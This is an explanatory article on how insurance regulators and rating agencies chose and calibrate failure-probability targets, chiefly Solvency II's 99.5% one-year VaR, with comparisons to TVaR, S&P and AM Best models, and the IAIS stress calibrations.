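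Under the regime that followed, each insurer estimated its own capital needs in an individual capital assessment. In 2004 the FSA told both life and non-life insurers to show it results at a confidence level equivalent to 99.5% over one year. In its announcement, which Mondo Visione republished, the FSA gave consistency between firms as the reason. That is a good reason to use the same figure for every firm, but it doesn't explain why the figure was 99.5% rather than 99% or 99.9%.

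Insurers and the FSA still reached different figures, although both were working to the same 99.5% standard. In the first round of assessments, general insurers put their capital needs at £14 billion, and the FSA raised the total by 13% to £15.8 billion, according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Industry ICA reviews impress regulator*.

Other models used similar levels. CEA and Mercer Oliver Wyman (2005), the European insurers' federation and a consulting firm, compared existing solvency models and found them moving towards one-year confidence levels "generally above 99.5%". When the Commission introduced its hypothesis in July that year, 99.5% was already the British standard and was at the lower end of the levels in that comparison. For the confidence level and the one-year horizon, Commission staff cited advice from CEIOPS, the committee of European insurance supervisors that came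 before EIOPA, and a 2004 report by the International Actuarial Association. They did not say that the Commission had copied the FSA.

### From working hypothesis to preferred option

The fullest official explanation is in the European Commission's *Solvency II Impact Assessment Report* (2007), which accompanied the proposal for the directive. Commission staff first had to decide whether to set a probability at all. Neither the existing EU rules nor the American system of risk-based capital aimed at one. The staff considered updating the old percentages, testing insurers against a set of bad scenarios, and copying the American system. They preferred to calculate capital for a specific probability of ruin over a set period, because this takes account of how an insurer's risks combine and rewards the company for reducing them. They also warned that insurers' internal models would be expensive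 and involve a lot of subjective judgement.

The staff chose the number later, with much less argument. They assumed that no supervisory regime can prevent every failure, which ruled out only a 100% confidence level. They then wrote that a 99.5% VaR over one year "is believed to roughly correspond" to a BBB rating for an insurer. They did not say who believed this, and they gave no default statistics to support it.

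For the alternatives, the Commission used a Standard & Poor's rating scale, taken from a report by the accountants KPMG. An insurer with 100% to 125% of the capital it is thought to need has "good" capital adequacy, which corresponds to a BBB rating. One with 125% to 150% is "strong" (A), and one below 100% is "vulnerable" (BB). The Commission called the "strong" standard "more onerous" and the "vulnerable" standard "less onerous", but gave no probability of insolvency for either.

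If the 100% mark is the 99.5% VaR and losses roughly follow a normal distribution, an insurer holding 125% of that amount has about a one in 1,600 chance of ruin in a year, and an insurer holding 150% has about a one in 18,000 chance. The "more onerous" option therefore covered an elevenfold range of probabilities, and the "less onerous" option had no lower limit.

The staff then gave each option marks for how well it met three objectives (effectiveness) and how cheaply (efficiency), from 0 to ++.

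| Option | Risk-sensitive standard for the whole EU | Protection of policyholders | International competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% chance of ruin | ++ effective, + efficient | + effective, + efficient | + effective, + efficient |
| More onerous | ++ effective, 0 efficient | ++ effective, 0 efficient | 0 effective, 0 efficient |
| Less onerous | ++ effective, ++ efficient | 0 effective, ++ efficient | ++ effective, ++ efficient |

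The less onerous standard has ten plus signs, the 0.5% option seven and the more onerous standard four. The European Commission did not add up the marks, and it would have been odd to choose the less onerous standard, which scored zero for protecting policyholders. It chose 0.5%, the only option without a zero, and described it as "an appropriate balance" between protection and competitiveness. But the marks depend on how the staff drew up the options. They compared 0.5% with an unspecified higher standard and an unspecified lower one, so any figure in the middle, such as 0.3% or 1%, would also have looked balanced.

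The staff did have one precise alternative, the 99.9% confidence level over one year that EU banking rules used for credit and operational risk. That level allows a failure probability of one in 1,000, a fifth of one in 200. The staff said people usually justify the higher level for banks by the need for financial stability. They did not estimate what it would cost insurers.

The Commission's staff did not estimate the cost of extra capital or its value to policyholders, the two quantities that Butsic later compared. They wrote that more capital would raise insurers' costs and that less would weaken protection, which is true at any level of capital. The choice of 0.5% was therefore a convention with sensible reasons behind it, but nobody had shown that it was better than slightly higher or lower probabilities. It may still have been a good choice. If Butsic's main example is typical, missing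 the ideal probability does customers little harm.

### What the second impact study tested

CEIOPS tried out the hypothesis in 2006 in its second Quantitative Impact Study (QIS2). Insurers in 24 countries recalculated their balance sheets and capital requirements under draft rules. CEIOPS's *QIS2 Technical Specification* called its valuation requirements "placeholder" ones and let companies reuse estimates from the first study.

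The draft SCR was between one and three times the old requirement for life insurers, and between 2.5 and 4.5 times for non-life insurers. These nominal ratios overstate the change because the old rules also contained hidden safety margins. Many countries did not let non-life insurers discount future claims to their present value, so technical provisions were higher than under the new rules. In some countries, insurers carried assets at their purchase price, which could be well below their current value.

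The Commission allowed for this with an "effective" ratio, which adds the hidden margin to the old requirement before comparing it with the new one. A hypothetical non-life insurer with an old requirement of 16 and a draft SCR of 48 has a nominal ratio of 3. If the old rules also made it value its liabilities 20 higher than the new ones do, it had to hold 16 + 20 = 36 against losses, and its effective ratio is about 1.3.

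On this basis, the increase for non-life insurers was much smaller. For life insurers, the requirement rose in countries where companies already valued their assets at market prices and fell, sometimes by as much as half, in countries where they used historical cost.

The European Commission also compared insurers' capital with the amount they would need. The ratio of capital to requirement was lower under the new rules than under the old ones for non-life insurers in sixteen countries and for life insurers in eleven. Average ratios mostly stayed above 100%. The Commission concluded that the European industry as a whole would not have to raise new funds, although some small non-life companies would, mostly mutuals and companies selling a single type of insurance. Part of their difficulty came from an adjustment for company size that CEIOPS had already dropped.

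The staff called these results "purely indicative and provisional". QIS2 was mainly about the design of the standard formula. It did not test which kinds of capital would count, the requirements for insurance groups, or internal models. The staff expected to update their analysis after a third study.

The same caution applies to the choice of 0.5%. QIS2 tested only one probability, so it could show that insurers could afford the draft formula but not how much more or less another standard would cost. If losses are normally distributed, a 99.9% VaR is 20% larger than a 99.5% VaR, and a 99% VaR is 10% smaller. The gap is wider for catastrophe insurers, whose worst years are far worse than a normal curve predicts. Still, for many companies the valuation rules probably affected the total cost more than the choice between a one in 100 and a one in 1,000 target.

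An industry's ability to pay is also a questionable basis for a safety standard. If European insurers had held half as much capital, the same reasoning would have supported a weaker rule, even though policyholders stood to lose just as much. Trainar instead noted that, with their existing capital, insurers had come through the shock of the early 2000s without any major bankruptcies. He argued that the new rules should not tie up too much capital at too high a cost. He also called the level of capital a decision for economic policymakers, because money invested in insurers is not available to the rest of the economy.

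Insurers' complaints about QIS2 were about its draft formula, which made them hold enough capital to survive a 40% fall in share prices and a 20% fall in property values. Critics thought this too severe for companies that hold shares for decades to match long-term obligations. The French and British finance ministries wrote to the European Commission in March 2007 proposing that the share-price shock vary with the expected holding period. According to the Commission, none of the critics objected to the 99.5% target, only to how CEIOPS had calculated the shock for it. This is decent evidence that 0.5% was uncontroversial by 2007. It also suggests that insurers saw more to gain from disputing how to calculate a one-in-200 loss than from disputing the choice of one in 200.

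### Why VaR and not TVaR?

The Commission faced more disagreement over how to measure the loss. Many supervisors preferred TVaR, which takes into account how bad the worst 0.5% of years are, because an extreme event can cause an already weak company to fail. Most reinsurers, whose business is covering extreme events, already used it.

VaR also has a mathematical flaw, which the staff acknowledged. The VaR of two risks combined can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose an insurer writes a policy with a 0.4% chance of costing it 100. Its 99.5% VaR is zero, because the loss is rarer than 0.5%. A second, identical but independent policy also has a VaR of zero, but together the two have a 0.8% chance of at least one loss, so the VaR of the pair is 100. An insurer that measured each policy separately would hold no capital against them. The TVaR is 80 for each policy and about 100 for the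 pair, so it reflects both the danger of each policy and the benefit of spreading risk across two.

The Commission's counterarguments were mainly practical. Most insurers and banks already used VaR, and managers understood it. TVaR would cost more to introduce, especially for small companies. It also depends on the shape of the distribution beyond the one-in-200 point, where there is hardly any data. The staff gave Hurricane Katrina as an example of an event too rare for proper statistical analysis, and put its frequency at once in 35 years. They wrote that insurers without enough data would have to make "haphazard assumptions", and that the resulting errors would hurt policyholders.

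The objection has some force, but it applies to VaR too. If one event in 35 years is too rare to analyse, so is a loss expected once in 200 years. TVaR adds to the problem because it also depends on losses in even worse years.

The staff thought the choice between VaR and TVaR would not affect the overall level of capital, because a TVaR rule could use a lower confidence level. They were right for normally distributed losses, where a 98.7% TVaR gives the same amount as a 99.5% VaR. An insurer whose bad years are rarer and more extreme would need more capital under the TVaR rule. Using TVaR could therefore have left the industry's total much the same while moving capital towards the insurers most exposed to catastrophes, which were the ones that worried the supervisors who wanted TVaR.

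In the end the Commission recommended VaR as the benchmark and proposed to let insurers with internal models use another measure if they could show it protected policyholders equally well.

### The legal text

Article 101 of the 2009 directive kept the figure unchanged and added details that the impact assessment had left open. It requires the calculation to cover "all quantifiable risks", including at least insurance, market, credit and operational risk. Operational risk includes legal risks but excludes risks from strategic decisions and damage to reputation. For existing policies, the calculation covers only unexpected losses, since the technical provisions cover the expected ones.

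Recital 64, in the preamble, gives the purpose in plainer words. Irish actuaries were explaining it to colleagues a month before the directive's final date, and a slide in Tomlin and McCrossan (2009) includes both of its versions. The slide gives the one-in-200 wording first, "or alternatively" at least a 99.5% probability that an insurer will meet its obligations over the next 12 months, which treats the two as equivalent. In 2007 the Commission had accepted that the 200 cases could be either years or companies.

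The wording also differs from Article 101 in a way that could matter to a policyholder. An insolvent insurer may keep paying claims for years, so the second version, read literally, is easier to satisfy than the VaR test. Article 101 is binding, and supervisors apply its stricter balance-sheet test. Neither text mentions the BBB rating or the insurers' competitiveness, the two reasons the Commission had relied on most.

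## What failure probabilities do rating agencies and other regulators aim for?

European Commission staff justified the 0.5% partly by likening it to a BBB rating. Rating agencies publish opinions on how likely borrowers and insurers are to pay what they owe. S&P Global Ratings uses a scale from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and B down to CCC and below. Investors call the top four categories investment grade. Moody's writes the same steps as Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on. AM Best, which concentrates on insurers, uses a scale from A++ down to D.

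Letter ratings rank companies from safer to riskier but don't include a probability of default. Agencies link the ratings to probabilities by counting past defaults, drawing up idealised tables of default rates and modelling how much capital a company needs.

### Past defaults and idealised tables

To find the default rate for BBB, an agency lists every company with that rating on 1 January and calculates the share that default by 31 December. It does the same for many past years and averages the results. To get rates over five or ten years, it follows each list for longer. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025) covers insurers together with banks and industrial companies, and gives every company equal weight however much it owes.

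Companies with good ratings rarely default within a year, so estimates of their default rates rest on very few cases. Of the 130 companies that defaulted in 2024 with a rating at the start of the year, 97 were already in the lowest category, CCC and below. Two investment-grade financial companies defaulted in 2023, a rate of 0.12%, and none did in 2024, according to S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Financial Services Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025). The 2023 figures imply a total of about 1,700 such companies, so one more default would have raised that year's rate by half. If defaults are independent, a year with none among 1,700 companies is still compatible with a true rate as high as 0.18%. S&P Global Ratings recorded no defaults among insurers in 2023 or 2024.

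Moody's deals with this scarcity by publishing an idealised table, mainly for rating securities backed by pools of loans. The table assigns a default probability to every step on the scale, including steps where almost no company has ever defaulted. For Aaa it is 0.0001% over one year, or one in a million, which is too low to confirm from corporate default history. For Baa2, the middle of the Baa category, it is 0.17% over one year and 3.6% over ten. Compounding the one-year figure for ten years would give only 1.7%. The ten-year figure is higher because some companies are likely to deteriorate before they default, which a one-year rate doesn't capture.

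### How S&P chose its confidence levels

An agency can also start with a probability and calculate the amount of capital it implies. S&P does this for insurers with a model that it revised in November 2023. S&P Global Ratings' *What is Risk-Based Capital in Insurance?* still presented the model as current in October 2026. The model estimates an insurer's losses at four levels of stress and compares each estimate with the insurer's available capital. S&P Global Ratings' *Insurer Risk-Based Capital Adequacy* (2023), a set of slides on the revision, gives the confidence levels. S&P presents them alongside the BBB, A, AA and AAA stresses in its methods for other sectors.

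| Stress | Comparable rating | Confidence level | Chance of a larger loss in a year | Capital needed if losses are normal | Capital needed if losses are log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | BBB | 99.5% | 1 in 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Substantial | A | 99.8% | 1 in 500 | 112 | 116 |
| Severe | AA | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 | 128 | 139 |
| Extreme | AAA | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 144 | 166 |

The last two columns are illustrative calculations, with the capital for the moderate stress set at 100. The log-normal distribution has a longer tail of large losses, and its standard deviation here is about 20% of the average. S&P uses this kind of distribution for more risks than it did before 2023. It acknowledges that there are too few data to measure losses at the higher levels directly, so it estimates the 99.5% loss and scales it up. The capital for an AAA stress therefore depends heavily on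 which distribution S&P assumes.

For natural catastrophes, S&P departs from its usual percentages and uses a one-in-200-year loss for the moderate stress, one in 250 for the substantial, one in 333 for the severe and one in 500 for the extreme. An insurer of Florida beach houses could therefore pass the extreme test, nominally a one-in-10,000 standard, with enough capital for a one-in-500-year hurricane season. S&P partly compensates by cutting the credit insurers get for spreading their risks by 10% in the substantial stress, 20% in the severe and 30% in the extreme.

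During the consultation on the model, insurers asked where the confidence levels came from. S&P Global Ratings' *RFC Process Summary* (2023) says that S&P chose them by analytical judgement, informed by its other methods and modelled outcomes, and did not base them on observed default rates for insurers. S&P aimed to rank insurers correctly and distinguish between them.

The levels align fairly loosely with those in S&P's other methods, although S&P calls them closely aligned. Its BBB stress for alternative investment funds is 99.7%, which leaves a one-in-333 chance of a worse outcome. Its AAA standard for securities backed by pools of debt is 99.999%, ten times as strict as its AAA standard for insurers.

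S&P set its lowest level at 99.5% partly because many regulators already used that standard, and it expected the match to help its discussions with insurers (S&P Global Ratings, *Credit FAQ*, 2023). In 2007 the European Commission had defended 99.5% by pointing to a rating. Neither S&P nor the Commission showed that one in 200 was the right probability for a BBB insurer.

### AM Best's ratio

AM Best compares an insurer's capital with its modelled losses in a single score, Best's Capital Adequacy Ratio (BCAR). AM Best (2022) defines it as

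$$\mathrm{BCAR} = \frac{\text{available capital} - \text{net required capital}}{\text{available capital}} \times 100$$

where the required capital is the VaR at a chosen confidence level. A score of 0 means that the insurer has exactly enough, and a score of 25 means that the VaR would use up three quarters of its capital. AM Best calculates the score at 95%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.6%. A presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2017) explains that one VaR reveals nothing about the losses beyond it, so AM Best looks at several.

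An insurer is "strongest" if it scores above 25 at the 99.6% level and "very strong" if it scores above 10 but no more than 25. It is "strong" if it scores no more than 10 at the 99.6% level but above zero at the 99.5% level. The lower categories are "adequate", "weak" and "very weak".

The invented insurer from the first section had own funds of 30 and an annual result with a standard deviation of 10. If AM Best measured its capital and risks in the same way, its required capital at 99.6% would be 26.5 and its score 11.6, so it would be "very strong". After it bought more shares and the standard deviation rose to 12, its score would be −3 at 99.5% but still positive at 99%. It would therefore be "adequate", although it would breach the SCR under Solvency II. To be "strongest" with its original investments, it would need capital of 35.4, which would give it a one-in-5,000 chance of ruin if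 its results followed a normal curve.

### Capital is only part of a rating

AM Best used to publish a table showing the rating that each score on its capital adequacy ratio (BCAR) suggested. It dropped the table when it revised its method because it thought the industry relied on the table too much (Carrier Management, 2016). AM Best now combines BCAR with factors such as liquidity, reinsurance and the quality of capital to judge balance sheet strength. It then adds operating performance, business profile and risk management to reach a rating (AM Best, 2024).

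These other factors have a large effect. In May 2026, AM Best reported in a *Best's Special Report* that nearly two thirds of American life and annuity insurers had the "strongest" BCAR assessment, but fewer than one in five kept that grade for the balance sheet as a whole.

Standard & Poor's took the same view in 2007, writing that its capital model "in itself, does not define a rating" (*New Risk-Based Insurance Capital Model*, 2007). S&P Global Ratings' later report *American National Group LLC* (2023) rates the company's capital as AAA for each year from 2020 to 2022, but lists better operating performance and stronger risk controls as factors that could raise its overall rating. The Society of Actuaries' *Rating Agency Perspectives* finds that the four agencies it covers weigh broadly similar factors, though each has its own capital model.

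S&P normally adjusts its model for an individual insurer only if the change would move total required capital by at least 5%. It first proposed 10%. It says smaller corrections create a false sense of precision. The 5% threshold is reasonable for sorting companies into a few grades, but if an insurer's true standard deviation is 5% higher than the model assumes, an apparent 0.5% chance of ruin is really about 0.7%.

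### Does 0.5% a year correspond to BBB?

Default rates suggest that the Commission's comparison made the 0.5% standard look somewhat stricter than it is. Across all types of companies, S&P's long-run average default rates are roughly 0.15% a year for BBB and 0.6% for BB, the category below investment grade, so a company with a 0.5% chance of default would be closer to BB. In Moody's idealised table, 0.5% also falls just below investment grade, between Baa3 at 0.42% and Ba1 at 0.87%.

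The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation 2015/35* (2015), which contains the detailed Solvency II rules, assigns default probabilities to the companies that owe an insurer money. A company with a BBB rating gets 0.24%. An unrated insurer whose own funds exactly equal its SCR gets 0.5%. It needs own funds of 122% of its SCR to get the BBB figure. By the Commission's figures, an insurer at the legal minimum is about twice as likely to default as a BBB company.

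The same rules imply that risk falls slowly as capital rises. If losses followed a normal distribution, an insurer with 122% of its SCR would have a 0.08% chance of ruin, a third of what the regulation assumes. The Commission evidently did not expect insurers' losses to follow that distribution.

Data specific to insurers support the original claim better. InsuranceNewsNet's *Best's Impairment Rate and Rating Transition Study* reports that from 1977 to 2011, an average of 0.24% of American insurers rated B+ or better by AM Best became impaired each year, against 3.73% of those rated lower. AM Best calls an insurer impaired when, for example, regulators publicly place it in rehabilitation or liquidation. The 0.24% covers ratings from A++ down to B+, which is roughly equivalent to BBB. The weakest insurers in the group must have become impaired more often than average, so 0.5% is plausible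 for them. More recent years look better, and *Best's Special Report* on impairments, published in June 2026, found none among the insurers AM Best rated in 2025.

Default rates and confidence levels also measure different things. A default rate counts companies that fail for any reason, including fraud, and it includes companies with far more capital than the minimum for their rating. A confidence level is the probability that a modelled loss will stay within a given amount of capital. The model covers only the risks its designers included, and it assumes that nobody rescues the company during the year. The table compares the two for S&P.

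| Rating | Chance of a loss beyond the model's level, before 2023 | The same chance since 2023 | Average share of companies defaulting in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| AA | 0.3% | 0.05% | about 0.02% |
| A | 0.6% | 0.2% | about 0.05% |
| BBB | 2.8% | 0.5% | about 0.15% |

Until 2023, the stress at S&P's lowest level, BBB, had a one-in-36 chance of being exceeded, while BBB companies defaulted at just over one-twentieth of that rate. A 99.5% standard was then slightly stricter than S&P's A level. Since 2023, it has matched the BBB level.

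S&P's confidence levels rose because its model changed, not because insurers became riskier. The old model gave little explicit credit for an insurer's spread of risks, and used lower confidence levels to make up for it. The new model raises the charge for each risk and then subtracts a separate benefit for diversification, which in many cases equals or exceeds the increase. S&P expected to change about 10% of its insurance ratings as a result, with more upgrades than downgrades. A confidence level therefore has a definite meaning only within a particular model. For example, 99.5% corresponds to a BBB rating in S&P's new model but not in its old one.

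The capital required for the same target level can change a lot. During the consultation, S&P first proposed that American insurers hold capital equal to 30% of their reserves for injured workers' claims, then cut this to 15% after insurers objected and it had looked at more data. Both figures were supposed to represent the 99.5% level.

### Why insurers aim higher than the law requires

Many insurers aim for a rating of A or AA, partly because of their customers. Someone buying commercial insurance can rarely judge whether the insurer will still be solvent in ten years, but their broker can look up its rating. Many brokers keep lists of insurers they will recommend, and a common minimum rating for commercial cover is A- from AM Best. Reinsurance contracts often let the customer cancel or demand collateral if the reinsurer's rating falls below a stated level, and some lenders and landlords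 specify a minimum rating for the building's insurer.

These customs create a sharp threshold that isn't in any law. An insurer that falls from A- to the next grade, B++, still has a rating that AM Best classes as secure, and its supervisor may have no complaint. But it could lose commercial clients quickly, though households buying motor insurance are much less likely to check its rating.

The extra capital may also be fairly cheap. With a standard deviation of 10 and normally distributed losses, the example insurer needs capital of 25.8 to meet the 99.5% standard and 32.9 to reach the 99.95% level that S&P compares with AA. At the 5% frictional cost that Butsic assumed, the additional 7.1 costs about 0.36 a year, on obligations of 100. An insurer could easily recover that by charging commercial clients a slightly higher premium for its better rating.

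Insurers also want to avoid intervention by their supervisors. A company whose own funds equal its SCR at the start of the year has an even chance of being below it at the end, if it makes no profit on average and raises no money. To limit the chance of a breach to 5%, the example insurer would need own funds of 42.2, or 164% of its SCR, which is more than it would need for S&P's AAA stress. So the wish to avoid intervention could by itself explain most of the capital that insurers hold above the legal minimum. It is hard to separate from the wish for a good rating, because the same capital serves both.

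S&P expects its requirements at the higher stress levels to exceed what regulators demand. It uses several levels to distinguish stronger insurers from weaker ones, whereas a regulator needs only the level at which it will intervene.

### What other regulators require

The Insurance Capital Standard is the closest international equivalent to Solvency II. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which brings together supervisors from more than 200 jurisdictions, designed it for large insurance groups that operate in several countries. The IAIS's *Insurance Capital Standard Calibration document* (2024) gives the target failure probability as 0.5% over one year, which it treats as 2.58 standard deviations where it assumes losses are normally distributed. The IAIS cannot impose the standard, so it applies only where members adopt it.

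Australia's supervisor, APRA, also uses 99.5% over one year. Switzerland and Canada use a 99% TVaR over one year, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The United States has no overall target. Its formula multiplies an insurer's investments, premiums and reserves by fixed factors, and regulators step in when capital falls below certain multiples of the result.

| Rule | Standard | Period | Standard deviations, if losses are normal |
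|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II | 99.5% VaR | One year | 2.58 |
| Insurance Capital Standard | 99.5% VaR | One year | 2.58 |
| Australian capital rules | 99.5% VaR | One year | 2.58 |
| Swiss Solvency Test | 99% TVaR | One year | 2.67 |
| Canadian capital targets | 99% TVaR | One year | 2.67 |
| United States risk-based capital | No overall target; 87.5% VaR for premiums and reserves | One year for premiums, until the last claim for reserves | 1.15 for those two risks |
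| Bank rules for credit risk | 99.9% VaR | One year | 3.09 |

The American 87.5% comes from *Solvency II Standard Formula and NAIC Risk-Based Capital (RBC)* (2012), a comparison of the two systems by a working party of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an association of general insurance actuaries. It allows a one-in-eight chance of a larger loss, but is less lax than it looks beside 99.5%, because the figure for reserves covers all the years until the insurer has paid its old claims, and estimates can go wrong by much more over that time than in one year. For investment-grade bonds, the formula allows for defaults over ten years. A single company's American requirement therefore mixes several probabilities and periods, and nobody can turn it into one chance of failure without modelling the whole company.

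Banks also complicate the comparison because their capital rules differ between loans and trading positions. The 99.9% in the table applies to loans, which a bank may have to keep until they go bad. For trading positions, the European Commission noted in 2007 that banks calculated capital as three times a 99% VaR over ten days, because traders can sell most positions quickly.

### Is a 99% TVaR stricter than a 99.5% VaR?

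For a normal distribution the two standards are almost identical. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the VaR and the TVaR at confidence level $\alpha$ are

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = z_\alpha\,\sigma, \qquad \mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\phi(z_\alpha)}{1-\alpha}\,\sigma$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal result exceeds with probability $1-\alpha$, and $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve at that point. At 99.5%, $z$ is 2.58, so the VaR is 2.58 standard deviations. At 99%, $z$ is 2.33 and the height of the curve is 0.0267. Dividing by 0.01 gives a TVaR of 2.67 standard deviations. A Swiss insurer would need about 3.5% more capital than a French one with the same losses, and its chance of ruin would be about one in 260.

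The gap grows when extreme losses are more common. On a normal curve, losses become rare so quickly that even the worst 1% of years are bunched close together, and their average is only a little beyond the one-in-200 loss. The losses of a hurricane insurer are less tightly bunched. Actuaries often describe them with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a loss $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$, and a lower $a$ means a fatter tail. The ratio of the two standards is then

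$$\frac{\mathrm{TVaR}_{99\%}}{\mathrm{VaR}_{99.5\%}} = \frac{a}{a-1}\times 2^{-1/a}$$

The TVaR standard requires 12% more capital when $a$ is 4, 19% more when $a$ is 3, and 41% more when $a$ is 2. Two regulators that require nearly the same capital from a motor insurer could therefore require very different amounts from a catastrophe reinsurer.

The 99% TVaR standard isn't always stricter than the 99.5% VaR standard. Suppose an insurer's only risk is a 0.6% chance of losing 100, the most its policy limit allows. Its 99.5% VaR is 100, since the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. Its 99% TVaR is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. It loses 100 in 0.6% of cases and nothing in the other 0.4%, so the average is 60. If the insurer held 60, it would meet the TVaR standard but still have a 0.6% chance of failing.

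### The same percentage on different balance sheets

These standards all apply to the gap between an insurer's assets and its obligations, so they depend on how regulators value the obligations. The invented insurer's best estimate was 95, and the risk margin brought its technical provisions to 100. Suppose the 95 is the present value, at 3% interest, of 110 that it expects to pay in five years. Three regulators who value these obligations differently could each require capital for a 99.5% VaR, with a standard deviation of 10, and still ask for different amounts of assets. The last column gives the chance that, after a year, the insurer has less than the 100 another company would charge to take over its obligations.

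| Obligations valued as | Value | Assets required | Assets above 100 | Chance of falling below 100 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected payments, with no discounting | 110 | 135.8 | 35.8 | 0.017% |
| Solvency II's best estimate plus risk margin | 100 | 125.8 | 25.8 | 0.5% |
| Discounted best estimate, with no margin | 95 | 120.8 | 20.8 | 1.9% |

The strictest of these regulators allows a one-in-5,700 chance of ruin and the most lenient a one-in-53 chance. The fall from 110 to 100 in this example, about 9%, isn't extreme, since the European Commission's analysis of the second impact study expected discounting to cut general insurers' technical provisions by about 15%.

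American rules are closest to the first row. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's working party, these rules generally don't discount reserves or add an explicit margin, so the missing discount is the safety margin. Its size depends on interest rates, not on how risky the claims are. At 5% the 110 would be worth 86 today, but at zero it would be worth the full 110, leaving no margin. American insurers can also value good-quality bonds at what they paid, adjusted gradually towards the final repayment. If interest rates rise, the market value of those bonds falls but their value on the balance sheet doesn't, which offsets part of the hidden margin.

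Rating agencies have to adjust for these differences to compare insurers from different countries. S&P counts reserve margins above the best estimate as capital if the insurer discloses them. It also lowers its capital charge for the risk that pensioners live longer than expected where local rules already require cautious reserves.

S&P's 99.5% test is stricter than some regulators' because of how it treats tax. An insurer that makes a loss may be able to deduct it from future taxable profits, and some regulators count this saving. S&P doesn't, because a company in serious trouble may never make those profits. Suppose the test uses a loss of 40 and the tax rate is 25%. The loss costs the insurer 30 if it can use the whole deduction, so an insurer with capital of 30 would just pass a 99.5% test that allows for tax but would be 10 short in S&P's.

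## How can a one-in-200 loss be calculated from a few years of data?

Once a regulator has settled on a 99.5% standard, someone has to estimate how large a one-in-200 loss is for each risk that insurers run. Few insurers have more than 10 or 15 years of comparable records, and a ten-year record has only about a 5% chance of including a one-in-200 year, so the estimate has to be extrapolated.

Under Solvency II, an insurer can calculate its SCR with the standard formula set by regulators or with an internal model that it builds and its supervisor approves. The standard formula consists largely of stresses, such as a given fall in share prices. The insurer calculates how much of its own funds it would lose under each stress and combines the losses. The Insurance Capital Standard works in a similar way, and the IAIS has explained where that standard's stresses came from.

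### From claims records to a stress

A life insurer loses money on life cover if its customers die sooner than it expected. The IAIS measures this risk by assuming that death rates rise permanently by a fixed percentage. To choose the percentage, it asked international insurers for at least ten consecutive years of actual claims, $A$, and expected claims, $E$, and looked at $A/E - 1$ for each year. If an insurer expected to pay 200 in a year and paid 206, the value for that year is 3%.

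The IAIS assumed that these yearly deviations were independent and all came from the same normal distribution, so 2.58 standard deviations again mark the 99.5% level:

$$\text{stress} = 2.58 \times s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the past deviations. For Japan this came to 6%, which implies that $s$ was about 2.3%. The IAIS considered the Japanese data good enough to rely on, but it still set the stress at 10%, adding a margin for prudence based on expert judgement. The other regions went as follows.

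| Region | Result from the 2018 and 2019 data | Other evidence | Stress adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6% | 2022 data consistent with 10% | 10% |
| China | 15% | Between 13% and 27% | 15% |
| Other developed markets | 10% | 2022 data supported 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Europe | 12.5% judged appropriate | 2022 data agreed | 12.5% |
| United States and Canada | Too little data | Too little data | 12.5% |
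| Other emerging markets | Too little data | Too little data | 12.5% |

Before any of these results, the IAIS had provisionally chosen 12.5% for every region, after reviewing existing rules and trying values between 10% and 15%. The American figure is therefore based on that initial choice and on an analogy with other rich countries.

If the normal curve and the Japanese standard deviation were both right, deaths would exceed expectations by 10% only about once in 117,000 years. Presumably nobody at the IAIS believes that, and the stress includes a margin because either assumption could be wrong. China's adopted stress of 15% is near the bottom of the range. If the true one-in-200 deviation were 27%, deaths would exceed that stress about once in 13 years.

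The data also measure single-year deviations, which may be due to a bad flu season, whereas the stress assumes that death rates stay higher permanently, which costs a life insurer far more. This makes the rule stricter than the calculation suggests. But ten years of ordinary fluctuations are very weak evidence of how likely a lasting change is.

Judgement had a larger effect on health insurance. For short contracts that cover medical bills, the IAIS measured how much claims varied from year to year, relative to their average. The result was 12.1% using the number of claims and 5.3% using the amounts paid. The IAIS picked 8% as typical, multiplied it by 2.58 to get 21%, and rounded down to 20%. Rounding raises the chance of a worse year only from 0.5% to about 0.6%. The choice of 8% has a much larger effect, because about one year in 20 will be worse than the stress if 12.1% is right, and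 about one in 12,500 if 5.3% is right.

Some stresses were not calculated from data. For short contracts that pay a long-term income to people who become ill or disabled, only one insurance group supplied ten years of data in 2019, and none did in 2022. The IAIS used Solvency II's stresses instead, because Solvency II has the same 99.5% target. The two systems' agreement on these figures is therefore not independent evidence that they are right.

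### Combining the stresses

An insurer is unlikely to suffer a one-in-200 stock market crash and a one-in-200 hurricane season in the same year, so adding up all its capital charges would produce too much capital. Both systems combine them with a square-root formula:

$$\text{total} = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \rho_{ij}\, C_i\, C_j}$$

Here $C_i$ is the capital charge for risk $i$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between risks $i$ and $j$, which is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same risk. If every correlation is 1, the formula adds up the charges.

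A hypothetical general insurer needs capital of 14 for market risk, 12 for ordinary claims, 6 for catastrophes and 4 for borrowers who default. These charges add up to 36. The IAIS sets the correlation between each pair of risks at 0.25, which reduces the total to 24.9. The table shows the total under other correlations.

| Correlation between every pair | Total capital | Reduction from 36 |
|---|---|---|
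| 0 | 19.8 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 29.1 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 32.7 | 9% |
| 1 | 36.0 | None |

The IAIS based the 0.25 on expert judgement rather than a statistical estimate, because correlations in a crisis can differ from those in normal times and it had little data on crises. Its experts classed each pair of risks as negative, null, low, medium or high, and it converted these labels into correlations of −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the experts had classed these pairs as "medium" instead of "low", the insurer would need 17% more capital. If "medium" is correct and the insurer holds 24.9, its chance of a loss larger than that is about 1.4%, nearly three times the target.

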